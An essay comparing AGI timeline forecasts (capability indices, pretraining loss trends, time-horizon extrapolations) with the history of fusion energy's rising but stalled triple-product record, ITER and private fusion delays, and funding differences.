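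Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. A statistical model estimates each AI's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so Epoch can compare systems that took different tests. Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154 in November 2025. Epoch's newsletter of November 11, 2026 reported a record 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has since roughly tied it. That is a gain of 20 points in a year, compared with an earlier pace of about 14 points a year for the best score.

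An earlier change of pace came in April 2024, when the index's best score began rising about 90% faster. Companies began training models to reason at length before answering around the same time. Epoch AI found no sign of the speed-up on WeirdML, a coding test that gives models only five attempts and no outside tools.

Pretraining loss is the newest public measure and the simplest. Language models first learn by predicting text, and the loss measures how badly they predict text they haven't seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, published the company's loss figures for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code.

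Cotra now works at METR and helped to analyse the data. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss, with a break in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before the break and 0.156 a year after it, 7.1 times as fast. At those rates, it fell further in the nine months after the break than in the three years before it.

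Pretraining loss, however, leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems by trial and error, as Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had roughly equal losses but capability scores of 127 and 149, according to Lorica (2026) in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that someone who had watched only the loss would have seen little progress between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it.

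If the break in 2026 is real, its cause matters for any forecast that extends the new line. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Such a catch-up can happen only once, so the loss would soon return to a slower decline. METR has also tried to explain why the loss broke its trend when the Epoch index and METR's own capability index did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer outputs, an ability that loss doesn't capture.

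### No agreed threshold

A rising line gives a date for AGI only if somebody marks the point on it that counts as AGI, and there is no agreed point on any of these scales. Mowshowitz quotes Yudkowsky's comment on OpenAI's graph that no one had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. The loss also has a floor, because text is never fully predictable, and nobody knows where the floor is. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) lists this among the measure's weaknesses, along with the difficulty of comparing figures between companies.

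Time horizons at least have a unit people understand, but forecasters still choose the threshold by judgment. Kokotajlo and Lifland forecast an "automated coder", an AI so good that an AGI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project reported that Kokotajlo had lowered the 80%-success time horizon he thought this required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. At that pace, the lower threshold alone brings the date forward by about six months.

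If growth stays exponential, even large disagreements about the threshold don't change the date much. Starting from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and doubling every 129 days, the 50% time horizon would reach one working month in mid-2027 and three working years in spring 2029. The second threshold is 36 times as long as the first but comes less than two years later.

That reassurance assumes that the measured trend eventually reaches AGI. An AI might complete very long software tasks and still lack something that the job requires. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, concede that it is unclear which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They add that people strongly disagree about whether time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute rises, and that this can lead to vastly different predictions.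 They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up software engineers at AGI companies, which is closer to what they want to predict but will be harder for outsiders to check.

### Different forecasts from similar trends

The difficulty of checking became obvious in November 2026. METR had unusually close access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that the company was making progress about twice as fast as before (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times) and guessed that about 80% of the speed-up came from AI. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

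Days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) said in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless somebody deliberately slows development. They mean an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. Kokotajlo had previously given even odds of this happening before 2029. The shift depends heavily on an estimate that the public can't fully examine, which weakens the claim that trend forecasts can be checked.

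Nostalgebraist, the blogger who had criticised Cotra's parameters, also doubts that coding agents explain the recent speed-up. A comment on the METR report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) notes that OpenAI's scores on the Epoch index began rising about twice as fast in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the cause. Anthropic's scores did the same in late 2025. Both speed-ups may have come from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, which Anthropic adopted later. If so, the recent speed-up is a one-time increase in pace and gives little reason to expect further acceleration.

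Other models built on similar data give later dates. Thomas Kwa's model, which has only eight parameters, predicts that AI will do 99% of AI research and development around 2032, according to the summary in METR's *Notes*.

The widest disagreement involves Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, both known for their work at Epoch AI. Dwarkesh Patel titled his April 2025 podcast interview with them "AGI Is Still 30 Years Away", which sounds like the fusion joke, but their forecasts began at 2045, about twenty years away. Erdil knows the trends well, but he thinks it is much harder for models to act independently over long periods than to acquire the specialised skills at which they have improved fastest.

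In an Epoch AI podcast from about the same time, Erdil recalled that in a November 2023 discussion with Cotra and Kokotajlo, Cotra's expected wait was about three times Kokotajlo's, and his own was about ten times Kokotajlo's. Erdil's latest median is 2040, about fourteen years away and at least five years earlier than the dates he and Besiroglu gave Patel in 2025. Kokotajlo expects a superhuman AI researcher within about a year, although that is a narrower milestone than the full automation Erdil forecasts.

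## Does the reply hold, given that fusion progress was also measured and rising?

Fusion researchers had a rising graph of their own. They have known since the 1950s that a reactor must make its fuel hot and dense and stop the heat escaping too quickly. They combine these requirements into one number, the triple product:

density × temperature × energy confinement time

Fusion happens in a plasma, a hot, electrically charged gas. The confinement time is roughly how long the plasma takes to lose its heat. Physicists give the temperature in kiloelectronvolts (keV), and one keV is about 12 million degrees Celsius.

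A higher triple product should bring a higher scientific gain (Q), the fusion energy released divided by the energy delivered to the fuel. At a temperature of about 20 keV, a tokamak needs a triple product of about 10²¹ keV s/m³ to reach scientific breakeven, which is a gain of 1.

*Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) lists the best published results from dozens of machines. In 1969 the Soviet tokamak T-3 reached 2.0 × 10¹⁶, about a fifty-thousandth of the breakeven figure. By the mid-1990s the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton had come within about 20% of that figure. No tokamak in the data has beaten TFTR's record, which is dated February 1995 in the paper's table and 1996 in its text. The doubling times below are calculated from the table.

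| Period | Record at the end | Machine | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969–1978 | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | Alcator A | 0.9 years |
| 1978–1984 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | Alcator C | 2.6 years |
| 1984–1995 | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | TFTR | 4.0 years |
| 1995–2025 | unchanged | TFTR | no growth |

From 1969 to 1995, the triple product outpaced Moore's law, as people often claim. It doubled every 1.7 years on average, while Moore's law has the number of transistors on a chip doubling about every two years. But all of the lead came before 1978, and after that the record triple product grew more slowly than Moore's law. A quantity that had doubled every two years since 1969 would have caught up with the record by about 2000.

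Someone who extended the trend in 1978 would have expected tokamaks to reach the breakeven figure in about 1983, but they still haven't. That forecast would have rested on nine years of data and a threshold fixed by physics. METR's trend in AI time horizons rests on less than four years of models and has no agreed threshold for AGI.

### Waiting for a bigger machine

Fusion's curve flattened partly because each step needed a larger machine. Heat escapes through the surface of a plasma, so a bigger plasma usually holds its heat for longer. TFTR's record shot had a confinement time of 0.28 seconds. ITER should reach 3.7 seconds and a triple product about nine times the tokamak record, but that record can't rise until someone finishes a machine able to beat it.

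ITER's builders have repeatedly postponed its target dates. Construction began in 2010, and the original target for first plasma was 2018, according to World Nuclear News' *Europe delivers final ITER vacuum vessel sector* (2026). In 2016 ITER's council moved the target to 2025, and the plan announced in 2024 aims for fusion with deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in 2035. The expected wait was eight years when construction began, nine years in 2016 and eleven in 2024. The 2035 milestone is more demanding than first plasma, so the latest delay is somewhat smaller than the dates suggest. Wurzel and Hsu put ITER's high-performance results in 2039.

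Work on ITER has gone better since the last delay. In late November 2026, engineers lowered the seventh of the tokamak's nine sections into place. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) reports that the project is about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule and should install the last two sections by spring or early summer 2027.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, an American company, hopes to get there sooner with SPARC, a much smaller tokamak with stronger magnets. Its design figures imply a triple product about eight times the record. *Commonwealth Fusion Systems aims to complete demonstration reactor with $1B funding round* (Trabish, 2026) quotes the company's chief executive, Bob Mumgaard, as saying in August 2026 that SPARC was "about 80% complete". In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, on the company's blog, Shankland (2026)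 expects SPARC to be the next machine to pass breakeven. In late 2023 it was due to be completed in 2025, and Wurzel and Hsu now list its results for 2027.

Helion, a company backed by Sam Altman, plans to draw electricity directly from the expanding plasma instead of boiling water. In June 2026 it received two state licences for its Orion plant and said it was the first company with the approvals needed to build and run a fusion power station (World Nuclear News, *Fusion plant clears regulatory milestone*, 2026). Three months later, *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026) reported that the company was hedging on its timeline. Helion had aimed to produce electricity by 2028. It now aims for full power by the end of 2030 (Heatmap, *What the CEO of America's Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants*, 2026).

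AI's curves depend partly on ever larger training runs, so they could flatten for the same reason the tokamak record did. If the next step needs a data centre that nobody will pay for, the trend will slow even if AGI is possible.

### A good score without a useful product

The first fusion experiment to pass scientific breakeven used lasers rather than a tokamak. The National Ignition Facility in California fires lasers at a fuel capsule smaller than a pea. Wurzel and Hsu report that the facility reached a gain of 1.5 in December 2022 and 4.13 in April 2025, by which time eight shots had exceeded breakeven.

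Yet the facility is far from being a power station. Scientific gain counts only the laser energy that reaches the target as input, and the lasers draw about 300 megajoules from the grid to deliver about two. At a gain of 4.13, the fusion energy released is about 3% of the electricity used.

ITER has a milder version of the problem. Its goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating, a gain of ten. World Nuclear News notes that running ITER may take another 300 megawatts of electricity and that the machine will generate none. A steam turbine that converted 40% of ITER's fusion power into electricity would yield 200 megawatts, less than the machine needs.

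Researchers can also raise the triple product without getting closer to a reactor. Alcator A set its 1978 record with very dense fuel at only 0.8 keV, while a reactor needs roughly 10 to 30 keV. Wurzel and Hsu warn that extra density or confinement can't make up for the wrong temperature. TFTR's fuel was hotter than it needed to be, at 43 keV. The highest gain in any tokamak came from the Joint European Torus (JET) in 1997, with a triple product about 40% below TFTR's.

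AI benchmarks can mislead in a similar way. In November 2026, Epoch AI published *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, which tested six recent models on tasks drawn from Epoch AI's own work. No model met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. Graders who marked the work by hand against that standard gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2. The two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores, so the index misses something that matters at work.

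In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output above better work by people, which is a serious flaw in a system meant to check its own work.

The test covers one small research organisation with high standards, and two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. AI work that falls short of an employee's standard can still save the employee time, whereas a reactor that returns 3% of the electricity it consumes is useless as a power source.

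### Money

Fusion's supporters often blame its delays on a lack of money. In 1976 the US Energy Research and Development Administration published *Fusion Power by Magnetic Confinement*, a plan with five levels of funding. The highest would lead to a demonstration plant in 1990 and the second lowest to one in 2005. At the lowest level, a practical plant might never be built. Annual funding peaked at nearly $470 million in 1984. By the late 1980s it had fallen below the plan's lowest level, adjusted for inflation, and for 1996 Congress cut it by roughly a third, to about $244 million.

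The budget cuts help explain why the United States built no successor to TFTR, which closed in 1997, but not why growth in the triple product had already slowed by 1984, when funding was at its peak. The plan's dates were also forecasts by people who wanted the money, so nobody can know whether full funding would have produced a plant by 1990.

AI companies have had far more money than fusion companies, but the gap is recent. AI Impacts' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems is the Same Scale as OpenAI* compared the two companies in late 2023, when OpenAI had 770 employees and Commonwealth had more than 600, plus over 100 contractors. OpenAI had raised about five times as much, mostly in a single investment from Microsoft. But OpenAI was two to three years older, and it had raised less than Commonwealth by the same age. AI Impacts took this as some evidence that investors did not value the two technologies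 wildly differently.

That is no longer true. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) reports that Commonwealth raised $1 billion in August 2026, the largest fusion funding round since its own in 2021. Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or more than $1 billion every six days. It also reports that Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion in future spending, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about 37 times the €22 billion cost that Voltgrid News gives for ITER.

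### Quick trials and early sales

Frequent attempts may matter as much as money. Turchi points out that people used to tell the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, which drives a spacecraft by expelling electrically charged particles. The joke stopped applying because engineers could run quick, frequent trials, and thousands of satellites now use electric propulsion.

Fusion's history supports Turchi. Researchers at the National Ignition Facility could change the fuel capsule or the laser pulse and fire again, and they nearly tripled the gain in 28 months. If the present schedule holds, ITER's engineers will have waited 25 years from the start of construction to their first fusion experiments.

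AI developers are much more like the laser team, or Turchi's rocket engineers, because they can test ideas on small models within days and release new leading models every few months. They may lose part of this advantage as the tasks get longer. An AI can attempt a one-hour coding problem thousands of times in a day, but finding out whether it can run a year-long research project may take much of a year.

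AI companies can also sell their systems before reaching AGI. A model that handles only part of a programmer's job is worth paying for, and the revenue helps fund the next model. A fusion company can sell a few by-products, such as magnets, but it can't sell electricity until a plant works. Each step towards fusion power therefore needs a government or an investor willing to wait for a return.

Early sales show that today's models are useful, but not that AGI is near. Customers might be happy with cheap, reliable coding tools, and companies might then earn more by improving them than by pursuing abilities that AI still lacks.

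### Fusion's finishing line

Fusion physicists know what they are aiming for, which is a large advantage over AGI. They can calculate a plasma's gain from its temperature and the product of its density and confinement time. This let them work out in 1969 how far T-3 was from breakeven, and it lets them estimate SPARC's gain before anyone switches it on. Their main uncertainty is whether the machine will reach the conditions it was designed for.

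AI researchers have no such formula, so AGI forecasts are less certain. The missing abilities could turn out to be easier or harder than expected.

Zoellner's comparison of AGI with fusion began with this difference, which still holds. *AGI is at least as far away as Nuclear Fusion* includes Zoellner's later remark that AGI has no equivalent of E = mc², which is also still true.

The premise that scaling up the AI designs of the time would never produce AGI has weakened. Yann LeCun still believes this about language models, but researchers no longer agree on it. Several forecasters who expect AGI within a few years are extrapolating from the progress of systems descended from those designs. Most physicists still expect a large enough tokamak to pass breakeven, although none has.

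The argument assumed that fusion was better funded than AGI, but Anthropic's commitments alone now exceed ITER's cost many times over. Fusion should still arrive first if the better-understood technology does, but AGI should if the better-funded one does, so we can no longer use the argument to predict which will come first.

Zoellner also doubted that fusion would reach "positive energy" by 2035. If that means scientific gain, the laser experiment of December 2022 already achieved it. If it means producing more electricity than is consumed, the question is still open.

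### Could AI spending stall too?

Fusion depended on governments, whose interest faded after oil prices fell in the 1980s. AI companies depend on customers and investors, who can also lose interest. Fortune reports that Anthropic's revenue growth slowed from about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to about 47% in the third, and that the company went from an operating profit to an operating loss of $567 million. Its spending commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. It can meet them only if revenue keeps growing quickly, the payments are spread over many years, or investors cover the difference.

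Scott Alexander's growth rates allow a rough estimate of the effect of a stall. If the largest training runs stopped growing today, only the 3.0-fold annual gain from better algorithms would remain, and a tenfold gain in effective compute would take about two years instead of one. The simplified calculation based on his figures, which put AGI in 2032, would then put it in about 2037.

The delay could be longer, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, and Patel and Han's experiments suggest that algorithms improve more slowly than 3.0-fold a year. But AI developers could keep training new models in the data centres they had already built. Tokamak researchers also kept experimenting after 1995, but their machines were too small to reach breakeven.
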